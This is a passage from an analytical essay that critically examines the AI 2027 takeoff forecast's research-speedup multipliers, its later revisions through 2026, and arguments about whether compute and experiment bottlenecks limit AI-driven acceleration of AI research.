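For the first step, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25)/ln 5, or about 0.40 years. The formula is a reconstruction; Kokotajlo and Lifland instead ran a simulation that interpolated the multiplier exponentially and drew the human-only times at random.

| Step | Formula, at median values | Published median | Published 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 0.40 years | 0.3 years | 0 to 0.95 years |
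| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 0.30 years | 0.3 years | 0.04 to 56 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 0.16 years | 0.16 years | 0.01 to over 100 years |

The formula reproduces the published figures well. The first step differs mainly because the 4-year figure leaves out the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the result to about 0.34 years. The 56 years in the second row is almost certainly a misprint for something like 5.6, because the same forecast gives 2034 as the late end of the range for reaching that milestone.

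In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The multiplier doubles about every two months in the first step, every month in the second and every three weeks in the third. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole process is slightly longer, about 13 months, because a long delay in any one step can delay all the later ones.

These medians are very uncertain. The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The late end of that range comes partly from assuming that training compute never grows, which slows the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland also think their upper limit of a million human-only years for the last step is probably too high. But the simulation holds the multipliers fixed, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about them, which is one of the main sources of doubt.

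Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted, expected slower progress. Their median for the first step was 0.55 years. Three of them estimated that the second step would take people 11.5 years without AI, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. They still expected it to take a full calendar year because they thought AI would help less, with an implied average speedup of around 12, compared with around 60 in the main forecast.

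### What a three-month lead is worth

At a multiplier of 25, three months of research equals more than six years at human pace. The actual head start of a leader three months ahead is smaller, because its multiplier was lower earlier in those three months. The table gives both figures, assuming that the leader follows the formula's path and the follower takes the same path three months later.

| The leader has just reached | Three months at its current multiplier | Actual head start, in human-paced years | Where the follower is |
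|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (5) | 1.25 years | about 1 | Not yet a superhuman coder |
| Superhuman AI researcher (25) | 6.25 years | 3 | A fifth of the way from coder to researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (250) | 62.5 years | 18 | Just past superhuman researcher |
| Superintelligence (2,000) | 500 years | 106 | Under halfway from superhuman to superintelligent researcher |

Measured in years of research at human pace, the head start grows from about one year to 106, while the calendar lag stays at three months. Later years of research bring less progress, so the gap in milestones grows much less, from about four-fifths of a step when the leader reaches the second milestone to about one and a half steps at the end. Still, a follower that doesn't yet have a superintelligent researcher when the leader has superintelligence is in a much weaker position than one that is a few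 months late with a better coding assistant.

These results depend heavily on the multipliers. Halving all of them would double the ten months to twenty, and a three-month lead would give only the advantage that the table shows for a six-week lead. The earliest multiplier affects the timeline most. If a superhuman coder sped up progress 2.5 times instead of 5, the first step would take seven and a half months rather than just under five. But halving the multiplier for superintelligence would add less than three weeks to the last step.

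## Are the research speedups assumed in AI 2027 credible?

AI 2027's four multipliers (5, 25, 250 and 2,000) are estimates rather than measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the 5 from a list of ways fast coding would help. They based the 25 mostly on small surveys, and extrapolated the two highest figures from the answers of eight friends. By late 2026 there was some evidence about speedups of around 2, but none about speedups in the hundreds.

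### The superhuman coder's 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole only 5 times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and the experiments would still take time to run. They base the estimate of 5 on four ways in which cheap, fast coding could get more out of the same compute, and one disadvantage.

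| Factor | Estimated effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running fancier experiments, which test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Lack of diversity, since the AI coders share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |
| Product | 5.8 (90% interval 3.4 to 10) |

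The largest factor comes from concentrating compute on one project at a time. Labs divide their compute among several teams, so that one team's experiments can run while another team writes code. If a team with 20% of the compute were given all of it, the team might go only 1.5 times as fast, because it would still spend much of its time coding. Once coding takes almost no time, it could go about five times as fast. The lab still can't run more experiments than before, but it can finish the most valuable work first. The size of the gain therefore depends on how much better the top project is than the rest, and on whether anyone can identify it in advance.

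Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5 rather than 5.8. They note that a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which points to a higher figure. But the same method gives an implausibly high result for the superhuman researcher.

Multiplying the factors as if they were independent makes the result look more precise than it is. The interval from 3.4 to 10 is only valid if some guesses are too high and others too low, so that the errors partly cancel. But the guesses could easily all be too high for the same reason, for example if compute limits research more than expected. The product is 1.9 if every factor is at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor is at the top. The factors also overlap, since stopping a failed experiment early saves less if the experiment was small.

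### The superhuman researcher's 25

A superhuman researcher would choose the experiments as well as code them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its multiplier in three ways.

| Method | Result | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying a longer list of factors | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Building up from a simpler case, using surveys | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjusting answers from interviews with researchers | 24 | 5 to 112 |

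The 417x speedup comes from multiplying the coder's 5x speedup by seven more factors, including 2 to 8 for having many AIs think about each experiment and 1.5 to 5 for their better research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland discard the result because it "feels too high". They are probably right, but the 5x figure came from the same kind of calculation, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

AI 2027's takeoff forecast starts by imagining a lab whose researchers all work 30 times as fast with no extra compute, so each has a thirtieth as much compute per subjective hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research to 40% of its pace, and extrapolate that a 30-fold cut would slow it to 22%. Thirty times 22% gives a speedup of about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best,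 and by between about 0.25 and 0.95 for lack of diversity.

Almost no data supports the estimate that research would run at 40% of its current pace with a tenth of the compute. An informal Twitter poll with 185 responses asked only how much *more* compute would help, and the median answer was that ten times as much would make research somewhat less than twice as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered a Slack poll that also asked about having a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of the current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they believe research at frontier labs needs more compute. Keeping 60% would have given a result of about 50 instead of 26, and using 20%, the lowest answer in the Slack poll, would have given about 10.

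The extrapolation also contains a small error. The stated formula gives 26% for a 30-fold cut, not 22%, and correcting this would raise the figure from 7 to nearly 8. Lifland would have raised it to about 10 anyway, because AIs can work around the clock, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it at 7.

The 24 comes from interviews in which five researchers considered a similar scenario. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this because the interviewees were asked about all AI progress, and roughly half of that comes from growth in compute, which AI researchers would not speed up. They then multiply by the same 2.5 to account for making every researcher as good as the best.

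The agreement between 26 and 24, which Kokotajlo and Lifland describe as surprising, is less impressive than it looks because both figures include the 2.5, which comes from a single survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25. They took the square root of that, 2.5, because they assumed that a company's actual mix of staff is already halfway between all-median and all-best.

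Without the 2.5, both methods give about 10. That is close to the median of 8 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which assumes that the AIs are only as good as the staff they replace. So these forecasts give similar speedups for large numbers of fast AI researchers. They differ mainly because AI 2027 also assumes that every one of those researchers is outstanding, and its estimate of how much that adds is based on eight people's guesses.

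### What the five researchers said

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives the individual answers of five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who were interviewed in March 2024. They imagined that 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, had taken over the company's work. They estimated how long the copies would take to make AI progress that would normally take several years.

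| Researcher | Normal time, and time with AI | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

A single average hides an important disagreement about whether the speedup keeps rising. Researcher 4 expects a burst of progress at ten times the normal pace, then only two to three times that pace for the next seven years' worth of progress. In AI 2027, the multiplier only rises. Researchers 1 and 5 do expect larger speedups over longer stretches, although Researcher 1's multiplier never exceeds 3.

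Most of the five named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main constraint. They disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One thought that nearly optimal choices would not be much better than the ones competent researchers already make. Another suspected that a small share of experiments produces most of the value, in which case better choices could help a lot.

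Five people are too few to settle whether these speedups are credible. Forethought found them through its researchers' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Forethought's scenario also assumed that compute would keep growing at its recent rate, whereas AI 2027's takeoff forecast holds it fixed.

The interviews suggest that multiplying separate factors may overstate the total speedup. Researcher 3 estimated speedups of 2 to 5 times from eliminating bugs, 2 to 4 from better design, 10 from smaller experiments and 10 to 100 from better priorities. These multiply to at least 400, but the researcher's direct estimate of the overall speedup was 20. Across the interviews, Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated a geometric mean of 14 from the separate factors, compared with 5 from the direct answers. If multiplication exaggerated the coder's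 5.8 by the same ratio, the true figure would be about 2. The direct answers may also have been too low, since the interviewees had little time to think about either kind of estimate.

### From 25 to 2,000

The eight friends also estimated, at the median, that a company where everyone had the best person's research taste would make progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had median taste. The superintelligent researcher is defined as being twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore square 3.25, which gives about 10, and multiply the 25 by 10 to get 250.

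AI 2027 estimates that the step from a superintelligent researcher to superintelligence is about 1.25 times as large as the step before it, which would multiply the research speedup by about 18. It lowers this multiplier to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, so the speedup rises from 250 to 2,000.

The extrapolation assumes that improvements in research taste keep bringing benefits at about the same rate well beyond human ability. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the benefits show no sign of levelling off among the best researchers, so it would be a strange coincidence if those researchers were close to the limit. They guess that the best possible taste is worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best human's, but call this reasoning highly speculative.

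Their argument makes it unlikely that the best human is exactly at the ceiling, but it gives little reason to think the ceiling is 1,000 times higher rather than three times higher. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that noisy experimental data limit how well anyone can choose experiments. If so, even a perfect researcher often couldn't tell in advance which experiment would work.

### Objections to the forecast

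Some critics cite Amdahl's law to argue that if gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with it, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only if the researchers keep doing the same work. An AI that chose experiments three times as valuable would triple progress without running any of them faster. This is a good reply, but it makes the forecast depend even more on research taste.

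Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, disputed the takeoff itself. They argued that the returns to research are probably near or below 1, given the need for data and experiments. Even if the returns started above 1, they would soon fall, and software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before the acceleration ended. They also suspected that AI research requires such broad abilities that AI might take over most other work first.

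Kokotajlo and Lifland answered with their own, higher estimate of the returns, and that dispute remains unresolved. They also expected labs to automate AI research early because labs have strong incentives to do so and plenty of data on it. Events have since supported that expectation, because AI took over much of the labs' coding well before most other jobs.

A broader complaint is that the forecast is opinion presented as a model. The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this complaint in June 2025 about AI 2027's companion forecast of when the superhuman coder will arrive. Titotal objected to people treating a rough model as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland answers that people can't avoid such decisions. Even without a model, someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on what AI will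 do to legal careers.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast, saying it relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence for anything else. That is a fair defence of making the forecast, but it means the results deserve about as much weight as the considered opinion of two well-informed people, with no extra weight for the simulation.

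### Takeoff with lower multipliers

The table uses the formula that converts human-only years into calendar time to test other multipliers, keeping the human-only times at 4, 19 and 95 years. Where the researcher's multiplier falls to 10 or 5, the table shows results both with the later multipliers reduced in proportion, since AI 2027 derives them from the researcher's, and with them unchanged.

| Change | The four multipliers | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
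|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 0.9 years |
| All halved | 2.5, 12.5, 125, 1,000 | 1.7 years |
| Researcher at 10, later ones unchanged | 5, 10, 250, 2,000 | 1.3 years |
| Researcher at 10, later ones in proportion | 5, 10, 100, 800 | 1.7 years |
| Researcher at 5, later ones unchanged | 5, 5, 250, 2,000 | 1.9 years |
| Researcher at 5, later ones in proportion | 5, 5, 50, 400 | 3.1 years |
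| No further rise after 25 | 5, 25, 25, 25 | 5.0 years |

Without the adjustment for talent, both survey-based methods give a researcher multiplier of 10. A multiplier of 5 is more pessimistic, but it would mean that a superhuman researcher speeds up progress no more than a superhuman coder does, which would be odd. If the coder's multiplier were 2 instead, the 3.1 years would become 3.6.

The FutureSearch forecasters' estimates imply something close to this pessimistic case. Their medians for the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher were 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year. If the multiplier rises tenfold over that step, as in AI 2027, it must start at about 4.5 to fit those medians. This is a rough inference from three people's medians, and their range for the calendar time was 0.1 to 2.1 years.

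Lower multipliers also shrink the capability gap that a given lead produces. In AI 2027, a follower three months behind is about one and a half milestones behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. With multipliers of 5, 5, 50 and 400, the same follower is a little over half a milestone behind. It already has a superintelligent researcher and is almost halfway from that milestone to superintelligence.

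A takeoff of two or three years would still be extraordinarily fast. AI 2027 would slow down much more if better taste stopped adding to the multiplier once AI matched the best human researchers. Superintelligence would then take five years (last row of the table), mostly because the last step requires 95 years' worth of human research.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced AI 2027's separate forecasts with a single simulation. It calculates the multiplier, which was previously assigned to each milestone by hand, from the amount of coding labour, the quality of research taste and the compute available for experiments. It also accounts for growth in compute.

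The simulation has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace a lab's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder, which also has to be very fast and cheap. The simulation estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure how long people would take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete. It then adjusts the trend for changes in compute, staff and help from AI.

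The second stage ends when AI matches the research taste of the lab's best researcher. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is by the time coding is automated, how quickly it improves, and how much research benefits from faster coding when compute for experiments is scarce. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the question is whether progress keeps accelerating.

The AI Futures Project tests this by asking whether each doubling of the multiplier would take less time than the last if only taste improved. In AI 2027's forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long, so taste alone can't sustain the acceleration. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

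This is substantially more conservative than the original takeoff forecast, mostly because it assumes that AI's research taste improves more slowly, based on how long AI has taken to pass through the human range in other skills. But the model still depends on a version of one of the original guesses, about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's.

Lifland thought the model predicted a somewhat too slow takeoff, partly because it leaves out the automation of chip design and production. He raised the simulation's 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year to 30%, and its 43% chance of doing so in under three years to 60%.

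Full coding automation also moved three to five years later, depending on which version of the old forecast one compares. At its median settings, the faster version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years as follows:

- about two years from smaller AI speedups before coding is fully automated;
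- about one year from new estimates for other settings, mostly about the trend in time horizons;
- about one year from slower expected growth in compute and staff;
- about one year from treating compute for experiments as a separate input.

Part of the two years that smaller speedups added to the forecast comes from correcting outright mistakes. The old timelines model didn't account for ideas getting harder to find, so a lab that doubled its research speed would have doubled its rate of software progress forever. In the model, the multiplier also rose too quickly between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. A bug caused about half of that error, and an optimistic choice of method caused the rest.

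METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the new model, in which it counts 33 parameters, and offers an alternative with eight. It objects especially to the parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project later conceded that this was a serious weakness and added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive.

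### The updates of 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their forecasts later in 2025. During 2026 they moved them most of the way back.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from faster progress in coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

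The AI 2027 scenario was holding up moderately well in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. AI's speedup of research lagged well behind the other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start.

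The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The coding forecast can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates.

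The same update made the model simulate the time needed to train each new AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This is in line with Ord's argument that research cycles can't become arbitrarily short. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

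A much larger change came on 10 November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which they calculated was five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

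The 1.7 figure covers all AI progress, including gains from growing compute, so it is not quite a progress multiplier. If software normally accounts for half of progress and AI speeds up only that half, software progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast to reach 1.7 overall.

All the contributors to the update now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They defined this milestone less strictly than AI 2027 did, as roughly the point where a lab would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the speedup of 1.7, the median was February 2027, but it was later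 when the simulations also had to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May.

Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the same assessment, calculating in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded.

The November evidence supports AI 2027's modest early multipliers and suggests that the December 2025 model cut them too far. But a speedup of about 2 doesn't test the higher multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000. Outsiders will also find the evidence hard to check, because Anthropic withheld most of what METR found informative. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. That is a reason to be cautious about using it to predict what comes next.

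In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes two objections to the update, after at first largely accepting METR's findings. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but reaching expert level in everything else may require data from outside AI research that labs can't gather quickly. Tadepalli also suspects that growth in compute for experiments caused some of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution would be smaller than 1.7, and the speedup would depend partly on the supply of chips, which better software can't increase.

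## Do limits on computing power and experiments stop the feedback?

If a lab replaced its staff with a million AI researchers overnight, it would still have the same chips. It would produce ideas and code much faster, but it would still have to run experiments to find out which ideas work.

Experiments already use most of labs' research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Automated researchers also need chips, and a chip that is running one can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

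A lab can save compute by testing ideas on small models, but the results may not hold for larger ones. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas fail on small models but work on larger ones. Ho suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, yet both became very important for later models.

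Training also takes months, and extra AI researchers can't speed up a run that has already started. A lab can finish sooner by running more chips at once, or by using its efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of improving models. Labs can also train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible way around the limit, but they know of no direct evidence on how much this can improve a model.

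### How well can researchers replace chips?

Much of the dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab minimising its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. If σ is 0, research needs the two in a fixed ratio, like lorries and drivers, and extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing. Economists call the inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

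The standard production function with a constant elasticity is

F = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here C is the compute available for experiments, E is research labour, a is the weight on compute, and F is total research effort. When σ = 1, the formula becomes F = C^a E^(1−a). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats F as the pace of software progress and gives the two inputs equal weight, so a = 0.5.

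Suppose labour grows from 1 to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.7, then ρ is about −0.43, and 100^−0.43 is 0.14. The average of 1 and 0.14 is 0.57, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives 3.7. A hundred times as much labour therefore makes research only 3.7 times as fast. If σ is 1, research goes ten times as fast, which is the square root of 100.

When σ is below 1, the pace also has a ceiling, because the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

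| Elasticity σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Growth in AI labour before acceleration ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.2-fold |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 | 5-fold |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 | 29-fold |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none | no end |
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | none | no end |

The last column assumes that AI does all the research and that the returns (λ/β) start at 1.2, the median in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. When σ is below 1, each extra 1% of labour adds less and less, so the returns eventually fall to 1 and the acceleration ends.

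These ceilings would rule out much of the AI 2027 scenario. An elasticity of 0.7 barely allows the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, but none of the later ones. An elasticity of 0.83 allows the superhuman researcher's 25 but not 250, and even 0.91 would not allow 2,000.

The ceiling also depends on the weight a, which should roughly match compute's share of research spending if labs spend sensibly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 drops from 5 to 2.6.

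The figure of 0.7 comes from American manufacturing, where it describes labour and capital. Erdil and Barnett cite it in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* to support their claim that the gain would be less than tenfold. They don't show their calculation, but the table gives a similar answer. Even if returns started at 1.8 instead of 1.2, acceleration would end after about a ninefold increase.

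Factories are weak evidence about AI labs, as Erdil and Barnett partly acknowledge. They also point out that, among the areas of software they have studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That suggests that experiments matter, but researchers might still be able to compensate for a shortage of them. Their 2025 claim that automating much of the programming in research had produced no dramatic acceleration is harder to maintain since METR's assessment of Anthropic.

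### What the labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025) give the only estimate of σ from the labs' own data, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They first work out when an explosion could happen with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as λ is greater than β, as in the simple growth equation. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, half of λ has to be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, for example, progress accelerates without limit only if σ is above 1.

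They then estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the labs bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. Firms do this when one input can easily replace another. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

But the relevant input may be the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, rather than the amount of compute. Whitfill and Wu measure this number by dividing research compute by training compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. By this measure, the same shift in spending suggests that labs needed these experiments even as their price rose. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The model doesn't allow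 negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier experiments.

It is unclear from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. The size of the ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

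Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest an experiment in which a lab gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compares their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a lab could use AI researchers instead. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be better evidence than the small polls about compute cuts that AI 2027 used for its multipliers.

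### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought's main reply is that the number of experiments can grow even when compute is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, which removes the ceiling for any value of σ.

This works only if labs can keep learning from models of a given capability. If they need experiments that use a fixed share of the compute of their largest training run, say 1%, better software doesn't help. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. Software progress didn't slow down, as it should have if these experiments were essential.

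That is probably the best argument against a tight bottleneck. It is weaker than it could be because some of the past decade's software progress may have come from larger training runs rather than from research.

Labs could also choose better experiments, design them more carefully and stop failing ones early. Forethought points out that a washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of a small-scale experiment, so estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck. Economists' estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having workers who are smarter or think faster. However, Forethought's evidence that smarter researchers would help a lot comes from the same survey of eight people that AI 2027 uses, so it doesn't independently support high multipliers.

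Forethought finds it implausible that, with unlimited superintelligent researchers, progress would be capped at less than ten times today's pace, and doubts that the cap would be even as low as 30 times. It therefore expects σ to lie between 0.83 and 1, and concludes that compute would probably not hold back an explosion until its later stages. That conclusion seems too confident. With 1,000 times the labour, research would be 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only ten times as fast at σ = 0.83. If the returns start at just 1.2, the table suggests that acceleration could end early even within Forethought's preferred range, unless experiments come to need less compute.

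Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite the compute bottleneck. Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong but still puts the chance of a similar leap in software at about 15%. The two sides therefore disagree less than one would expect from their arguments.

### Software progress that depends on scale

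Some apparent software progress may come from more compute. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. At that rate, training would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' designs differ too little to explain such a large gain.

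Better data probably explains a lot of it. Labs have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and synthetic data aimed at the skills they want. One method is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation mostly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, which helps a follower more than a leader.

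Ho's other explanation is that some methods become more valuable as models grow. Ho cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. When trained with about 10^15 operations, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 3 × 10^16, it was 26 times as efficient. Its advantage therefore grew about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a more than 20,000-fold advantage. Most of this gain came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

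If this is typical, researchers made a few important discoveries, and labs then benefited from them over several years by building bigger models. This kind of progress would run out if compute stopped growing, which is further reason to suspect that published estimates of the returns to research are too high. After studying the evidence, Ho came to think an explosion was less likely but did not rule it out.

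The Transformer comparison is only suggestive, because it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. It also shows that using a discovery can take far more compute than making it, because the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in experiments with less than a millionth of the compute of a 10^23-operation run. But a team at the University of Chicago's XLab reported in a guest post for Epoch AI that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

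Progress from better data may depend less on scale. Ho notes that models improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. If so, AI researchers might speed up progress just by building better training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. In their calibration, software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so making software ten times as efficient takes ten times the research effort. The feedback can therefore sustain itself only if a 15-point gain makes research ten times as productive, which is an increase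 of about 15% per point. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 15-point gain makes research less than four times as productive.

They describe this as a very rough calculation, and they think the return has been rising. The result depends heavily on the pace of software progress. If we used Ho's figure of tenfold a year instead of threefold and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But if much of that tenfold progress comes from larger training runs, that part would not continue with fixed compute and shouldn't count towards the threshold.

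Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts, because AI will speed up some kinds of improvement more than others. AI can quickly check whether new code runs a model faster, whereas testing a new architecture may require expensive training. The easy gains can run out. If the low-level code on a lab's chips is 50% efficient, perfect code would run only twice as fast.

Tadepalli argues that AI must improve fast enough in both capability (doing more research tasks) and efficiency (doing them with less computing power). This requirement concerns the chips that run the AI researchers, not those that run experiments. He rejects the assumption, common in simpler models, that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

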